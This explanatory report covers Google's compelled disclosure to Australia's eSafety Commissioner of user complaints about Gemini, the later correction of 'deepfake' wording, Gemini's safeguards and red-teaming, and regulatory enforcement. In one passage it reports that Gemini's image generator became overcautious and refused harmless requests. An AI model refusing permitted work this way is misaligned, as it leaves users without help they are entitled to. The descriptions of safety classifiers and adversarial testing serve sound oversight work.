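# Google's disclosure to Australia's eSafety Commissioner of user reports about Gemini

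## What did eSafety ask Google, and under what law?

In March 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, published a summary of Google's answers to compulsory questions about terrorist and violent extremist material. The summary, *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025), includes two figures about Gemini, Google's generative AI service. Over eleven months, Google received 86 user reports of suspected AI-generated child sexual exploitation and abuse material, and 258 user reports that it reviewed under policies covering terrorist and violent extremist material, among other things. A user report is an unconfirmed complaint or piece of feedback about something Gemini produced. eSafety first described all 258 reports as being about suspected terrorist or violent extremist material, but corrected this in July 2025.

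### Rules without force, questions with force

eSafety is short for the eSafety Commissioner, a name that covers both an official (Julie Inman Grant at the time) and the office that supports the official. Much of its work starts from complaints. People write to it about the bullying of children, the abuse of adults, intimate images shared without consent or illegal content, and it can order a company to take the material down. The Google disclosure came out of a different part of the Online Safety Act 2021, which deals with how companies run their services as a whole.

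Under that part of the Act, the Minister for Communications can set out what the government expects of online services. The Minister did this in January 2022, in a legal instrument called the Basic Online Safety Expectations (the Expectations). Under the Expectations, companies should take reasonable steps to make their services safe to use, keep unlawful and harmful material to a minimum, give users a way to complain, and enforce their own terms of use. Companies can choose how to meet them. The Expectations apply to social media, messaging and a wide range of other apps and websites that people can reach from Australia, including some services that offer generative AI.

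Courts cannot enforce the Expectations. If a company fails to meet them, eSafety's only direct sanction is to publish a statement saying so. Separate industry codes and standards bind companies on the worst illegal content, including pro-terror material, but eSafety based its questions to Google on the Expectations.

Section 56(2) of the Act lets eSafety give a company a written notice requiring a one-off report on how far it met the Expectations over a stated period. A company that does not comply faces a civil penalty. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025) gives the maximum as 500 penalty units for an individual and five times that for a company, or A$782,500 at the guidance's rate of A$313 per unit. eSafety can also issue a formal warning or an infringement notice, or apply for an injunction. A company cannot withhold an answer because it is commercially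 confidential, but it can ask eSafety not to publish it.

So companies risked a fine for refusing to describe their safeguards, but truthfully describing weak ones could still embarrass them. The government intended this, and wrote in its explanatory memorandum to the Act about encouraging improvement by "imposing reputational costs for non-compliance".

The law requires a company to answer only as far as it is able. If the company does not collect a piece of information and cannot obtain it, eSafety tells it to check whether relevant alternative data would be acceptable and then offer that instead. Much of what the public can learn from a notice therefore depends on the records the company keeps. Google, for instance, could not tell eSafety how many of its user reports about Gemini it had confirmed.

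This arrangement may soon end. *Digital duty of care* (Mallesons, 2026), a law firm's note on the government's draft legislation, described a new regime that would replace the Expectations. Parliament passed digital duty of care legislation in November 2026 (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*).

### Why Google, and why Gemini

On 18 March 2024 eSafety sent demands under section 56(2) to six providers: Google, Meta, WhatsApp, Reddit, Telegram and X. (Meta owns WhatsApp, but eSafety treats them as separate providers.) The demand to Google ("the Notice") covered YouTube, the file-storage service Google Drive, and Gemini from 1 April 2023 to 29 February 2024 ("the report period").

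eSafety explained its choice of companies in an announcement that month, *Tech companies grilled on how they are tackling terror and violent extremism*. A report from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, had ranked mainstream platforms by the prevalence of terrorist and violent extremist material. Telegram came first, YouTube second and X third, followed by Facebook and Instagram, with WhatsApp in eighth place. Reddit was on eSafety's list because the gunman in the Buffalo mass shooting in New York State had cited it in a manifesto as having played a role in his radicalisation. None of the six had supplied this kind of information through the OECD's voluntary reporting framework, and Inman Grant gave that as a reason for using compulsion.

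Inman Grant also said it was "no coincidence" that eSafety had picked these companies, since there was evidence that terrorists exploited their services. A year later, eSafety wrote more guardedly that its choice of recipients does not in itself indicate how concerned it is about them. The two statements are in some tension, and the earlier one probably better explains why eSafety included YouTube.

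The ranking does little to explain why eSafety asked about Gemini, since people don't use Gemini to post videos for one another. For Gemini, eSafety pointed to reports that extremists were experimenting with generative AI. Earlier that month Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed organisation, had reported that users of an Islamic State forum were comparing Gemini with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. This is a fair reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence of misuse, because people who compare chatbots have not necessarily got anything harmful out of one. In a shorter key findings document, also titled *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025), eSafety raised a more general worry that tools that make realistic images and videos quickly and easily could produce vast quantities of illegal material.

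eSafety asked Google what it did to keep illegal material out of Gemini's training data, how it stopped users from requesting such material, and whether it scanned what Gemini produced. It also asked whether Google embedded marks in Gemini's output so that others could recognise it as AI-generated, and about red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to misuse it. Finally, it asked how many reports Google had received during the report period about synthetic terrorist and violent extremist material and synthetic child sexual exploitation and abuse material from Gemini. "Synthetic" means AI-generated, whether text or image. The figures 258 and 86 are Google's answer to this last question.

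### From questions to publication

eSafety sent each company a template to fill in. The template mixed yes-or-no questions with requests for data and space for free text, and eSafety wrote a different set of questions for each company, around its services, their risks and whatever was still unknown about its safety practices.

The companies had until 6 May 2024, 49 days, to answer. Google answered on 22 May, presumably with an extension, since eSafety had granted several and the only company it found in breach was Telegram, which answered five months late.

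eSafety checked that each company had answered every question and followed up on anything unclear. It then drafted a summary of each company's answers, showed the company the draft and the tables about its services, and considered any objections before finalising the text. eSafety published the final text on 6 March 2025, more than nine months after Google answered and a year after the report period ended. It cautions that companies may have changed their tools and policies in the meantime.

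eSafety did not verify the answers. It looked for gaps and unclear wording, and took the facts from the companies, which have to respond truthfully and accurately. Part of the difficulty is that nobody else holds the information: only Google knows in detail what its internal tools do or how many complaints reach its reviewers. The Gemini figures are Google's own count, then, given under legal compulsion but without an outside check.

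eSafety also left some things out. It withheld commercially confidential information, and, after consulting law enforcement agencies and other experts, it withheld the particular signals that companies use to spot offenders and to stop banned users from returning. If a detail is missing from the published summary, that does not show that Google failed to supply it.

All data in the report is global unless eSafety marks it otherwise. It did not mark the Gemini counts, so 258 and 86 are worldwide totals and don't show how many reports came from Australia.

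### What the Notice meant by TVE and CSEA

TVE is eSafety's abbreviation for terrorist and violent extremist material and activity. There is no universally accepted definition of either terrorism or violent extremism, as eSafety acknowledged, so it gave the companies a description to guide them. TVE may include, without being limited to, material or activity that:

- depicts or includes a terrorist act, as Australia's Criminal Code defines one, wherever in the world it takes place
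- advocates carrying out a terrorist act
- promotes, incites or instructs in crime or violence in order to advance a political, religious or ideological cause
- has the effect, intended or not, of promoting or glorifying material or activity that rests on terrorist or violent extremist ideologies
- promotes or celebrates terrorist leaders, organisations or groups, or their actions or ideologies.

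Some material that fits one of these descriptions is still not TVE. eSafety's examples come from the defences in Australian criminal law for news reporting and for scientific, medical, academic or historical research. The descriptions are not limited to pictures or video, so a chatbot's written instructions for an attack and a fabricated film of one would both qualify.

eSafety asked the companies to answer using the closest equivalent to this description in their own rules. For YouTube and Drive, Google used its category of "violent extremist content". For Gemini, it cited its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which forbids promoting or generating violent extremist or terrorist content. Google said this policy covers anything that relates to, incites or celebrates terrorism or violent extremism. Two companies reporting on TVE might therefore be counting rather different material.

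CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse. In eSafety's usage, abuse involves the sexual assault of a child. Exploitation is the broader category and includes material that sexualises a child without necessarily showing abuse. CSEA covers conduct, such as grooming, as well as images and videos.

The Notice was about terrorism, but it also produced a figure for CSEA because eSafety's questions about preventing misuse of Gemini covered both harms. eSafety put its general CSEA questions only to Reddit and Telegram this time, since Google, Meta, WhatsApp and X had already reported on that subject in earlier rounds.

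### Why no other company has a comparable figure

Readers can compare companies to some extent on the older kinds of service, and several performed poorly. eSafety reported that Telegram, WhatsApp and Messenger had no measures to detect livestreamed TVE, five years after the Christchurch mosque attacker broadcast his killings on Facebook Live. The median time to deal with a user report of TVE was 59.5 hours on Meta's Threads and 31.3 hours on Reddit, compared with 4.2 hours on Facebook's main feed. WhatsApp took about a day, but that figure assumes a wait of up to 24 hours and, for direct messages, is based on only four reports. WhatsApp's moderators covered six languages, compared with 109 for Meta's.

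There is no such comparison for generative AI. Only Google, Meta and X had to answer questions about it, according to a footnote to eSafety's key findings. Meta's assistant, Meta AI, had not launched in Australia when eSafety sent the notices, so Meta received a limited set of questions about its preparations. Meta described red-teaming before launch and an internal risk assessment that considered terrorism and child sexual exploitation. The report contains no count of complaints from Meta AI users. X had the Grok chatbot, but it had challenged its notice before a tribunal and eSafety had no answers from it. OpenAI and Microsoft, which make the two chatbots that the Islamic State forum users were comparing with Gemini, were not among the six companies that received notices.

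Of the companies eSafety asked, only Google both had a generative AI service available in Australia and gave an answer, so only Google has a figure. Other chatbots may have drawn more or fewer reports of this kind over the same months. The report doesn't show whether 258 and 86 are high or low for a service like Gemini.

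## What do the figures 258 and 86 count?

Both figures come from a two-row table on page 99 of the March 2025 report. The row for terrorism and violent extremism (TVE) lists 258 user reports, with a note that Google reviewed them "under Gemini's Dangerous Content policies – which includes TVE content". The row for child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) lists 86, with a note that Google's child safety team reviewed them. Google could not give the number of confirmed reports for either row.

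The Dangerous Content policies are rules about what Gemini may produce. They cover terrorism and violent extremism, but eSafety did not list what else they cover. Some of the 258 reports were about other subjects, and eSafety has published nothing that shows how many.

The figure of 86 could also be somewhat broader than its label, because Google sent the child safety team any synthetic content "related to child safety" and gave CSEA only as an example. But Google later asked eSafety to correct its description of the 258, and eSafety recorded no such request about the 86, so the label for the 86 is probably more accurate.

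### How a complaint reached the count

Every Gemini answer came with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A user who pressed thumbs down could write a comment and choose one of three tags: "Offensive/unsafe", "Not factually correct" or "Other". Users could also choose "Report Legal Issue", which led to Google's general form for reporting content on any of its services. On that form, they had to select Gemini and then fill in another form.

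Google's Trust and Safety team analysed the thumbs-down reports. If an output broke a policy, the team tagged it and took steps to stop Gemini from giving similar responses. Legal reports went first to staff Google calls "LCPS agents". They could accept the removal request, reject it or ask for more information. When they took something down, they passed the report to Trust and Safety. Complaints about child safety went to the child safety specialists, whichever route the user had taken.

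None of the three tags mentions terrorism or children. "Offensive/unsafe" could apply to a bomb recipe or a rude joke, so Google must have sorted the complaints in some other way to get 258 and 86. It presumably received far more than 344 thumbs-downs in eleven months from a service open to most of the world. eSafety did not publish how Google sorted them. If a reviewer read each output and classed it as Dangerous Content, Google had already removed many mistaken complaints. If software picked out every comment containing the word "terrorist", the 258 could still include many of them.

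The figures also depend on who complains. The thumbs-down button is inside the conversation, so the person pressing it is usually the person who wrote the prompt. Someone who asked for instructions for an attack and got them has no reason to report it. People who do report are more likely to have received something they didn't ask for, to be testing Gemini's limits, or to object to how it answered a question about a war. From July 2023, Google let users share conversations through public links, so other people could see some outputs, but an extremist probably wouldn't share one with somebody likely to complain.

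When a reviewer confirmed child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA), Google reported it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. Yet Google could not tell eSafety how many of the 86 user reports it had confirmed, and eSafety published no explanation for this.

### How the reports became "deepfakes"

eSafety did not repeat the qualification from page 99 in the executive summary, where it wrote on page 6 that Google had received 258 user reports "about suspected synthetic TVE being generated by Gemini". It also gave the figure without the qualification in its key findings document, which is much shorter and probably read by more people.

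eSafety went further in the press release, quoting Inman Grant as saying that the 258 reports were about "suspected AI-generated deepfake terrorist or violent extremist material or activity". The word "deepfake" does not appear in the page 99 table or in the two summaries of it.

Reporters worked from the press release. Reuters' *Google reports scale of complaints about AI deepfake terrorism content* (2025) opened by reporting more than 250 complaints that people had used Google's AI to make "deepfake terrorism material". Further down, the story attributed that description to Google's own report. Reuters also wrote that eSafety had called Google's disclosure a "world-first insight" into how people might be exploiting the technology, but in the release that phrase describes the findings on how all the companies deal with terrorist material.

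A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the figures were "the total global volume of user reports, not confirmed policy violations". The fuller version of the story includes this reply, but an earlier version by Reuters reporter Kaye, which a US radio station published, does not. Both versions mention that Google had not said how many complaints it had verified. As quoted by Reuters, Google addressed only whether the complaints had been confirmed. It did not address the possibility that many of them were not about terrorism.

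Google raised that problem with eSafety on 9 May 2025, nine weeks after publication. eSafety agreed that it had left something out. In the Addendum, dated July 2025, it told readers that both summaries should have described 258 user reports reviewed under the Dangerous Content policies, a category "broader than only synthetic TVE content". It reworded the page 99 table in the same way. eSafety's position is that it can't rewrite a published report, because the report is an exercise of its legal powers at a particular time. It therefore added footnotes to the original documents pointing to the Addendum.

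The Addendum presents the correction as a response to additional information from Google. This somewhat understates eSafety's responsibility, since the substance of the correction was already on page 99. Google is also partly to blame, because eSafety asked for the number of reports about synthetic TVE and Google gave the number for a wider category, with a short note in brackets.

On 30 July 2025 eSafety corrected the press release in two places, one of them a quotation from Inman Grant. Both now say the 258 reports are about "suspected AI-generated synthetic dangerous content, including TVE", without the word "deepfake". The quotation therefore differs from the one eSafety attributed to the Commissioner in March, though eSafety notes the change in a footnote. eSafety did not change what it said about the 86.

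eSafety also left its argument unchanged. In both versions, Inman Grant says the figures show how critical it is for AI companies "to build in and test the efficacy of safeguards". That warning is still fairly sound after the correction. eSafety wants companies to build in safety before anyone has proved harm, and a few hundred complaints about dangerous output are a good reason to ask how well the safeguards work. But in the executive summary eSafety went further, writing that Google had tested Gemini for these harms and that "despite this" the reports came in. That wording suggests that the safeguards failed, which unconfirmed complaints can't establish. Google's own testing found no weaknesses related to TVE during the report period.

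### Who fixed the story

The correction doesn't seem to have travelled far. eSafety Commissioner's *Responses to transparency notices*, the web page where readers can download the report, offers the Addendum alongside it and explains why eSafety issued it. Elsewhere the old wording lived on:

- In December 2025 Medianet, a service that distributes press releases, still carried eSafety's original release, "deepfake" included.
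- That same month the radio station still had its copy of the early Reuters story, unchanged.
- In May 2026 iTnews' *Google reports scale of complaints about AI deepfake terrorism content* still had the original headline and opening. Above the story stood the line "Gemini used to create material", which turns the complaints into a fact.
- In June 2026 Capital Brief's *eSafety report shows 'serious gaps' in how tech firms tackle harmful content* still gave the 258 as reports of suspected synthetic TVE.

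The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, may matter more in the long run, because researchers count and classify its entries. Its entry on the disclosure, *Google Reports Alleged Gemini-Generated Terrorism and Child Exploitation to Australian eSafety Commission*, refers to 258 complaints about "AI-generated deepfake terrorism content". The database published this description in May 2025, before the Addendum, and had not changed it by August 2026. The entry relies on one news report, the fuller Reuters story, but its description leaves out Google's statement that the complaints were not confirmed violations. It lists "victims of deepfake terrorism content" among those allegedly harmed. It dates the incident to 5 March 2025, when the news came out (already 6 March in Sydney), and an automated classifier has filed it under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The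 database counts the disclosure as one incident, although the number of real incidents behind it is unknown.

### Could Gemini make a deepfake?

A deepfake is normally a realistic fake image, video or recording, often of a real person. Gemini could not make deepfakes for most of the reporting period.

The service was called Bard until February 2024, and Google's count presumably includes reports about it under that name. According to Google's *Release updates*, a log of changes to the service, Bard started showing pictures in its answers on 23 May 2023, but it took them from Google Search and gave a source for each. Google's *What’s ahead for Bard*, a post from the same month, said that the company would add an image generator made by Adobe "in the coming months". The log has no entry for that addition during the report period. Users could upload their own images from 13 July 2023, and from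 November Bard could also draw charts.

Google added image generation to Bard on 1 February 2024. *Bard's latest updates* announced the feature in English in most countries and described filters meant to prevent images of named people. A week later, *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024) announced the new name. Users then began posting pictures in which Gemini had drawn historically white groups as racially diverse, and on 22 February Google stopped it from generating images of people (The Star, *Google suspends Gemini AI chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people*, 2024). The next day, Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

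Gemini could generate images on only the last 29 days of the 335-day report period, about 9% of it, and images of people for only about three weeks. The log records no tool for making video in that time.

Every report about something Gemini generated before February 2024 must have been about text, or at most a chart. February probably brought more than the 22 or so of the 258 reports that a steady rate would have produced, because Google launched an image generator and a mobile app that month, and a new image generator attracts people who want to see what it will draw. eSafety published no monthly figures and no split between text and images, so February may have produced a large share of the reports. Some may have been about pictures that a reasonable person would call deepfakes. A picture of a flag can also be terrorist propaganda, even if it shows no people, and Google did not pause images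 of flags.

Still, many of the 258 reports, and perhaps most, were probably about text. Those reports could be serious, since usable instructions for an attack could do more damage than a fake photograph of one. The same timeline applies to the 86 reports, which could include written material such as a story that sexualises a child.

### From reports to misuse

To estimate from the 258 reports how many times Gemini produced TVE, one would need three more numbers: the share of the reports that concerned TVE, the share of those that reviewers confirmed, and the share of all TVE outputs that users reported. Assuming one report per output, the estimate is 258 multiplied by the first two shares and divided by the third.

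None of these shares is public, so the following example is invented. Say that half of the 258 reports concerned TVE, which makes 129, and that Google confirmed a fifth of those. That leaves about 26 real cases. If users reported 1% of such outputs, 26 confirmed reports imply about 2,580 outputs in total. If they reported 10%, the total is about 258, which matches the published figure purely by coincidence. Other assumptions, just as invented, move the answer much further:

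| Share of reports about TVE | Share of those confirmed | Share of TVE outputs that users reported | Implied number of TVE outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1% | about 2,580 |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | about 258 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | about 26 |
| 100% | 100% | 1% | 25,800 |

The largest answer is about a thousand times the smallest, and nothing in the disclosure rules out either of them.

So 258 is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of pieces of TVE that Gemini produced. Some of the reports were about other things, and Google did not confirm how many were about separate, genuine pieces of TVE. Nobody believes, either, that users reported every piece Gemini produced. The 86 has the same two problems, although uncertainty about what else the category includes is less serious there.

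Even the calculation above makes the data look more informative than they are, because it assumes a single reporting rate. People who come across something horrible by accident may report it fairly often, but people who set out to get it, who worry a regulator most, will almost never do so. The reporting rate for deliberate misuse could be close to zero, in which case the number of reports is almost no guide to how much misuse there is. The count can also overstate deliberate misuse, because a confirmed report means that Gemini produced something it shouldn't have, but the user may have been a curious teenager or a researcher checking the filters.

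Calculating a rate also requires a denominator. Twenty-six cases would be one in about 38,000 if there were a million prompts, but one in about 38 million if there were a billion, and a company might reasonably regard those as very different problems. eSafety did not publish the number of Gemini users or prompts alongside the reports. The denominator was also growing quickly. Google opened Bard to more than 180 countries and territories in May 2023, added the European Union, Brazil and over 40 languages in July, and opened it to teenagers in most countries from November. The service could therefore have become considerably safer per prompt even if the number of complaints rose every month.

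## What safeguards did Google describe, and where were the gaps?

Google described safeguards to eSafety at every stage, from Gemini's training data to the answers users saw. At several stages it had tools aimed specifically at CSEA, but for TVE it relied more on general filters. The table is based on eSafety's summary of Google's answers for the report period.

| Stage | CSEA | TVE |
|---|---|---|
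| Training data | Hash-matching, classifiers, exclusion of known web addresses | Exclusion of known web addresses, SafeSearch, in-house tools |
| Text prompt | Dedicated classifier, plus general prompt classifiers | General prompt classifiers, covering "violent content" |
| Uploaded image | Hash-matching against known files | Classifier for policy violations, including TVE |
| Answer, before the user sees it | Response classifiers, plus one for sexually explicit material | Response classifiers |
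| Answer, afterwards | Human review of suspect answers from a sample | Same |
| Watermark | SynthID | Same |

### Known files and new ones

Hash-matching compares a file with a list of files already judged illegal or prohibited. Software reduces each file to a short code, called a hash, and compares the codes, so a company can look for abuse images without keeping copies of them. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that Google belongs to, runs a database that companies use to share hashes of terrorist images, videos, PDFs and web addresses.

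A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, is a code that identifies one exact file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. A perceptual hash captures roughly what a picture looks like, so an edited copy still gets a similar code. The difference matters for terrorist footage because it tends to spread in many versions. Facebook found 800 visually distinct versions of the Christchurch attack video within days. PhotoDNA, a perceptual tool that Microsoft helped develop, has a reported error rate of one in 50 billion.

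Neither kind of hash can find a picture that Gemini has just made, because it isn't on any list. For new material, a company needs a classifier, which learns from examples of prohibited and permitted material and estimates how likely a new item is to be prohibited. The company has to choose how high that estimate must be before the software blocks something. A lower threshold stops more propaganda but also blocks more history essays. On a social network, staff typically check what a classifier flags, but a chatbot answers in seconds, so its software has to block or allow material without human review.

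### From training data to answer

Google first filtered Gemini's training data. For CSEA, it removed known videos with CSAI Match and known images with a tool of its own, and used classifiers to look for previously unidentified material. It also excluded web addresses known to link to abuse images. For TVE, it excluded addresses that led to known prohibited content or to content it had recently removed. It also used in-house tools and SafeSearch, a filter meant to catch some images of explicit sex, violence or gore. SafeSearch would presumably miss extremist material that contained only text.

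Apart from certain categories such as CSEA, Google leaves some harmful material in its training data so that the model can recognise new examples and respond appropriately. It cited an academic study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, in support. The argument is reasonable, since a model never trained on extremist slogans is less likely to recognise one. But a model trained on manifestos can also imitate them, so Google has to rely more on later checks. eSafety asked Google to define the "high-risk content" it had publicly said it filtered out, but the published summary contains no clear definition.

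Prompt classifiers estimated whether the topic of a user's request could lead to an answer that broke Google's policies. Google could then block the prompt or steer Gemini towards a safer answer. Google said it did not ban keywords for either harm, but that Gemini might refuse some queries containing terms on a blocklist, which seems to be a limited form of keyword ban.

Google also used a classifier to check text prompts specifically for CSEA, and compared uploaded images with hashes of known CSEA. For TVE, it had an in-house classifier trained to find policy violations in uploaded images. Google did not describe a dedicated classifier for new CSEA images that users uploaded, although the policy-violation classifier may well have covered them.

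Response classifiers then checked Gemini's answer before the user saw it and blocked it if it failed. Google said this check covered anything that would meet the definition of TVE. For CSEA, it added a separate classifier for sexually explicit answers. Checking responses was probably the most important safeguard against synthetic material, because it examined what Gemini had produced, even when the prompt looked innocent. It was also one of the stages where Google treated TVE and CSEA most alike.

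After Gemini answered users, monitoring tools evaluated a sample of the answers, and an algorithm flagged suspect ones for human review. eSafety did not publish the sample size or the reviewers' findings. This information could have been very useful, because a random sample would give a much better estimate of how often Gemini produced TVE than user complaints do. Google could also close the accounts of users who broke its rules seriously or repeatedly, but eSafety did not publish how many accounts were closed.

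Gemini also put an invisible watermark, SynthID, into the images and text it generated. For images, one neural network alters the pixels slightly and a second detects the alteration. Google designed this mark to survive filters, colour changes and compression. For text, SynthID slightly adjusts the probabilities the language model uses to choose each word or piece of a word, which leaves a statistical pattern that software can look for.

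A watermark helps other people identify AI-generated content only if they can check for it, and it doesn't prevent anyone from generating that content. Google told eSafety that customers of Vertex AI, its cloud platform for building AI products, could check content for "their own watermarks", and that people using Google Search had some additional features. A moderator at another company may not have had an easy way to find out whether Gemini had made a suspicious poster.

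### The missing terrorist hashes

eSafety's main criticism of these safeguards was about uploaded images. Google compared them with hashes of known CSEA but not of known TVE, even though it already used GIFCT's terrorist hashes on YouTube and on files that people shared from Drive.

The criticism is fair. Google kept its terrorist hashes in an internal database, which it said was available to all its services that used hash-matching for TVE. Gemini already used hash-matching for CSEA, so adding the terrorist hashes would probably have taken little work.

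It would also have done little about synthetic TVE. The check could have caught a user who uploaded a known propaganda picture and asked Gemini to translate the slogan or write a caption, and it could have given Google a reason to look more closely at that user's account. But it would have had no effect on typed requests, and it could not have recognised new images or text that Gemini produced. Users could upload images on only 232 days of the report period, so the check would have had nothing to examine on the other days. If Google had reused the exact-match tools it listed for YouTube and Drive, the check would also have missed edited copies. Probably few, if any, of the 258 user reports were about something it would have stopped.

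eSafety published no explanation from Google for leaving the check out of Gemini. Google did explain why it does not scan files that people store privately in Drive. Part of that explanation was about privacy, but part of it could apply to a chatbot too. Google said that there is no agreed definition of TVE, that a match does not show why somebody has a file, and that mistakes could get in the way of legitimate research or journalism. On the parts of Drive where it did use automated tools, people had to review 96% of the unique items that the tools flagged.

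This argument has some merit, because a student might well upload an Islamic State poster to a chatbot and ask what it means, whereas hardly anyone has a lawful reason to upload a child abuse image. That is a good reason not to ban every user whose file matches, but a much weaker reason not to check for matches at all, because Google could respond to a match by steering Gemini towards a more careful answer. Google was also already running a classifier on the same images, and a classifier can't determine why a student has a poster any better than file matching can.

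eSafety left that image classifier out of both its executive summary and its key findings. Someone who read only those could easily conclude that Gemini accepted terrorist images without any check, when the gap was narrower: Google had a tool that could recognise such images, but not the more reliable one for images that experts had already identified.

In the Addendum, eSafety added information about Google's other services. It said that YouTube had used classifiers alongside hash-matching to detect variations of known TVE, and that Google had used a tool that found partial matches in videos shared from Drive. eSafety therefore limited to YouTube its criticism that Google detected only exact copies.

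### Did Google check text prompts for terrorism?

eSafety also wrote, in both summaries, that Google used classifiers to scan text prompts for CSEA but not for TVE. Google's fuller answer is hard to square with a literal reading of that.

Google said that its prompt classifiers looked for topics that could lead to an answer in breach of its policies, including prompts that "may result in violent content". Those policies forbid terrorist and violent extremist content (TVE). By that description, the classifiers should have picked up at least some requests for TVE, such as those seeking help with an attack. Google did not describe a text classifier built specifically for TVE, although it did describe one for CSEA. If eSafety meant a classifier of that specific kind, its statement matches the published answers.

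The distinction matters in practice because much TVE is not obviously violent. A recruitment leaflet or a flattering biography of a terrorist leader may not mention violence, and a classifier trained mainly on violent requests could miss requests for either. The response classifiers might still have caught the output, since Google said they covered TVE by definition.

When Google asked for corrections after publication, the Addendum recorded no objection to the statement about text prompts. This is only weak evidence for eSafety's version, since a company may leave an unhelpful sentence unchallenged for many reasons.

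The published answers don't show whether Google trained or tested the prompt classifiers on TVE, how often they missed it, or which languages they worked in. Google reported 104 languages for its YouTube classifiers but gave no figure for Gemini's. The answers also don't show whether each safeguard was in place for all eleven months, during which Google added image uploads and then image generation.

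### What testing found

Google said it red-teamed Gemini for both harms. It tests its generative AI products before launch, periodically afterwards, and again when it adds a feature or retrains the underlying model.

Three internal groups tested Gemini during the report period. Engineers tried to trick Gemini into behaving badly. The trust and safety teams ran fixed sets of adversarial prompts and compared the responses on topics such as violent extremism. Child safety specialists did their own testing in a controlled environment.

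Google also used outside testers in 2023. Experts tested Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, with their own methods and prompts, and wrote their reports independently. For Gemini Advanced, the product built on that model, Google used 120 "power users, key influencers and thought-leaders", another 50 power users recruited through outside firms, and testers with a background in security. The 120 looked at safety as well as Gemini's persona, coding and factual accuracy. Google did not say how many of the outside testers knew much about terrorism, or how much time any of them spent on it.

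Google also built test sets of thousands of adversarial text and image prompts, which it said "may include" prompts meant to elicit TVE. It used them to test the classifiers alone and then the whole product, including how often Gemini still broke the rules with every protection in place. eSafety did not publish that rate, which would have shown violations as a share of the prompts tested. The user reports can't be turned into a similar rate because they lack a total to compare them with.

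The red-teaming found no vulnerabilities related to TVE, which Google described as "indicating that no changes were needed". It did find some violations related to CSEA, and Google responded by adding blocklists of terms. Google said none of those violations amounted to reportable child sexual abuse material.

The user reports do not contradict these results. They are unconfirmed, and not all of them are about TVE. Even if some were genuine, Gemini could have passed the tests and still failed occasionally in use. Suppose, hypothetically, that testers tried 3,000 prompts about TVE and Gemini handled every one correctly. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 3 in 3,000, or one in 1,000, so a million such prompts from users could produce up to 1,000 failures. The real rate may well have been lower, because ordinary users mostly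 ask easier things than testers do.

Still, the conclusion that "no changes were needed" is too strong. Finding no weakness justifies some confidence, but how much depends on how hard the testers looked, and Google did not say how many tests it ran for TVE. Google says it tests new features, yet it had to restrict Gemini's image generator within weeks of launch. The reason was unrelated to terrorism, but the episode shows how quickly many users can find problems that testers missed or underestimated.

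### What Google has changed since

Gemini has since changed. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of technical summaries, lists Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026, and separate audio models. Google has also expanded its testing. Its *Progress Report* (2026) states that its main content red team ran more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and AI agents. Automated red-teaming now supplements human testing. The other safeguards look similar to the earlier ones: safety filters outside the model, monitoring after launch with human review, and marks of origin in synthetic output.

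Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is more specific about child safety than about terrorism. The company filtered the training data for pornographic and violent content and for material that breaks child abuse laws. The model met the required child safety thresholds before launch. The card mentions no equivalent threshold for terrorism and violent extremism. Its list of safety policies names child sexual abuse and exploitation but not terrorism, which presumably falls under "dangerous content" or, in some cases, hate speech.

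In Google DeepMind's automated tests, the safety of Gemini 3 Pro's text answers improved by 10.4 percentage points over the previous model. The safety of its answers about images seems to have fallen slightly, by 3.1 points, although reviewers attributed such losses overwhelmingly to false alarms or minor cases. Neither figure separates terrorism from the other subjects. Google DeepMind still listed attempts to get round the model's safeguards as a main risk, better controlled than before but "still an open research problem". The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers the next version, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its approach to safety evaluation.

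In its documentation for business customers, Google Cloud similarly describes a protective layer in Gemini's default settings against child sexual abuse material and the reproduction of copyrighted content. Customers cannot adjust this layer.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on monitoring after launch, action against accounts, and safeguards that operate while the model is answering. Its assessment of misuse includes cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These differ from propaganda but overlap with TVE when a terrorist wants technical help.

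None of this settles whether Google has closed the gap that eSafety criticised most, the lack of a check for known terrorist images. In *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people*, Abizaid, a Google vice-president for trust and safety, described the current checks. Some look for known child sexual abuse material. Others assess whether a query might break Google's policies, which prohibit violent extremism, and then block it or produce a safer response. These checks are close to what Google described to eSafety in 2024. Neither Abizaid nor the Gemini 3 Pro card mentions a check for known terrorist images.

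## What has eSafety been able to compel and check since?

eSafety obtained Google's answers about Gemini with a power that companies were still testing. When it published the figures in March 2025, it had already warned Google over an earlier set of answers. X was disputing eSafety's right to ask such questions, and Telegram had an unpaid penalty.

### Companies that resisted

In February 2023 eSafety sent Google an earlier notice, about child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA). Google did not answer a number of the questions, and gave generic answers to some that asked for specific information. The Commissioner found that Google had not complied as fully as it could have, and gave it a formal warning but no fine.

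X did worse in the same round, leaving some boxes blank. In October 2023 eSafety gave it an infringement notice for A$610,500, which a company can pay to settle a matter without going to court. X went to the Federal Court instead, lost, and appealed.

Google did better with the 2024 Notice, for which eSafety recorded no breach. The warning may have helped, though eSafety asked different questions in the two notices.

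X also challenged the notice it received alongside Google in March 2024. The Act lets eSafety set the "manner and form" of a company's report. X disputed whether this allows eSafety to ask questions at all, and whether eSafety can focus them on a single subject such as terrorist and violent extremist material (TVE). According to eSafety, the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews officials' decisions, held that the Commissioner may ask questions but must frame them by reference to the Expectations.

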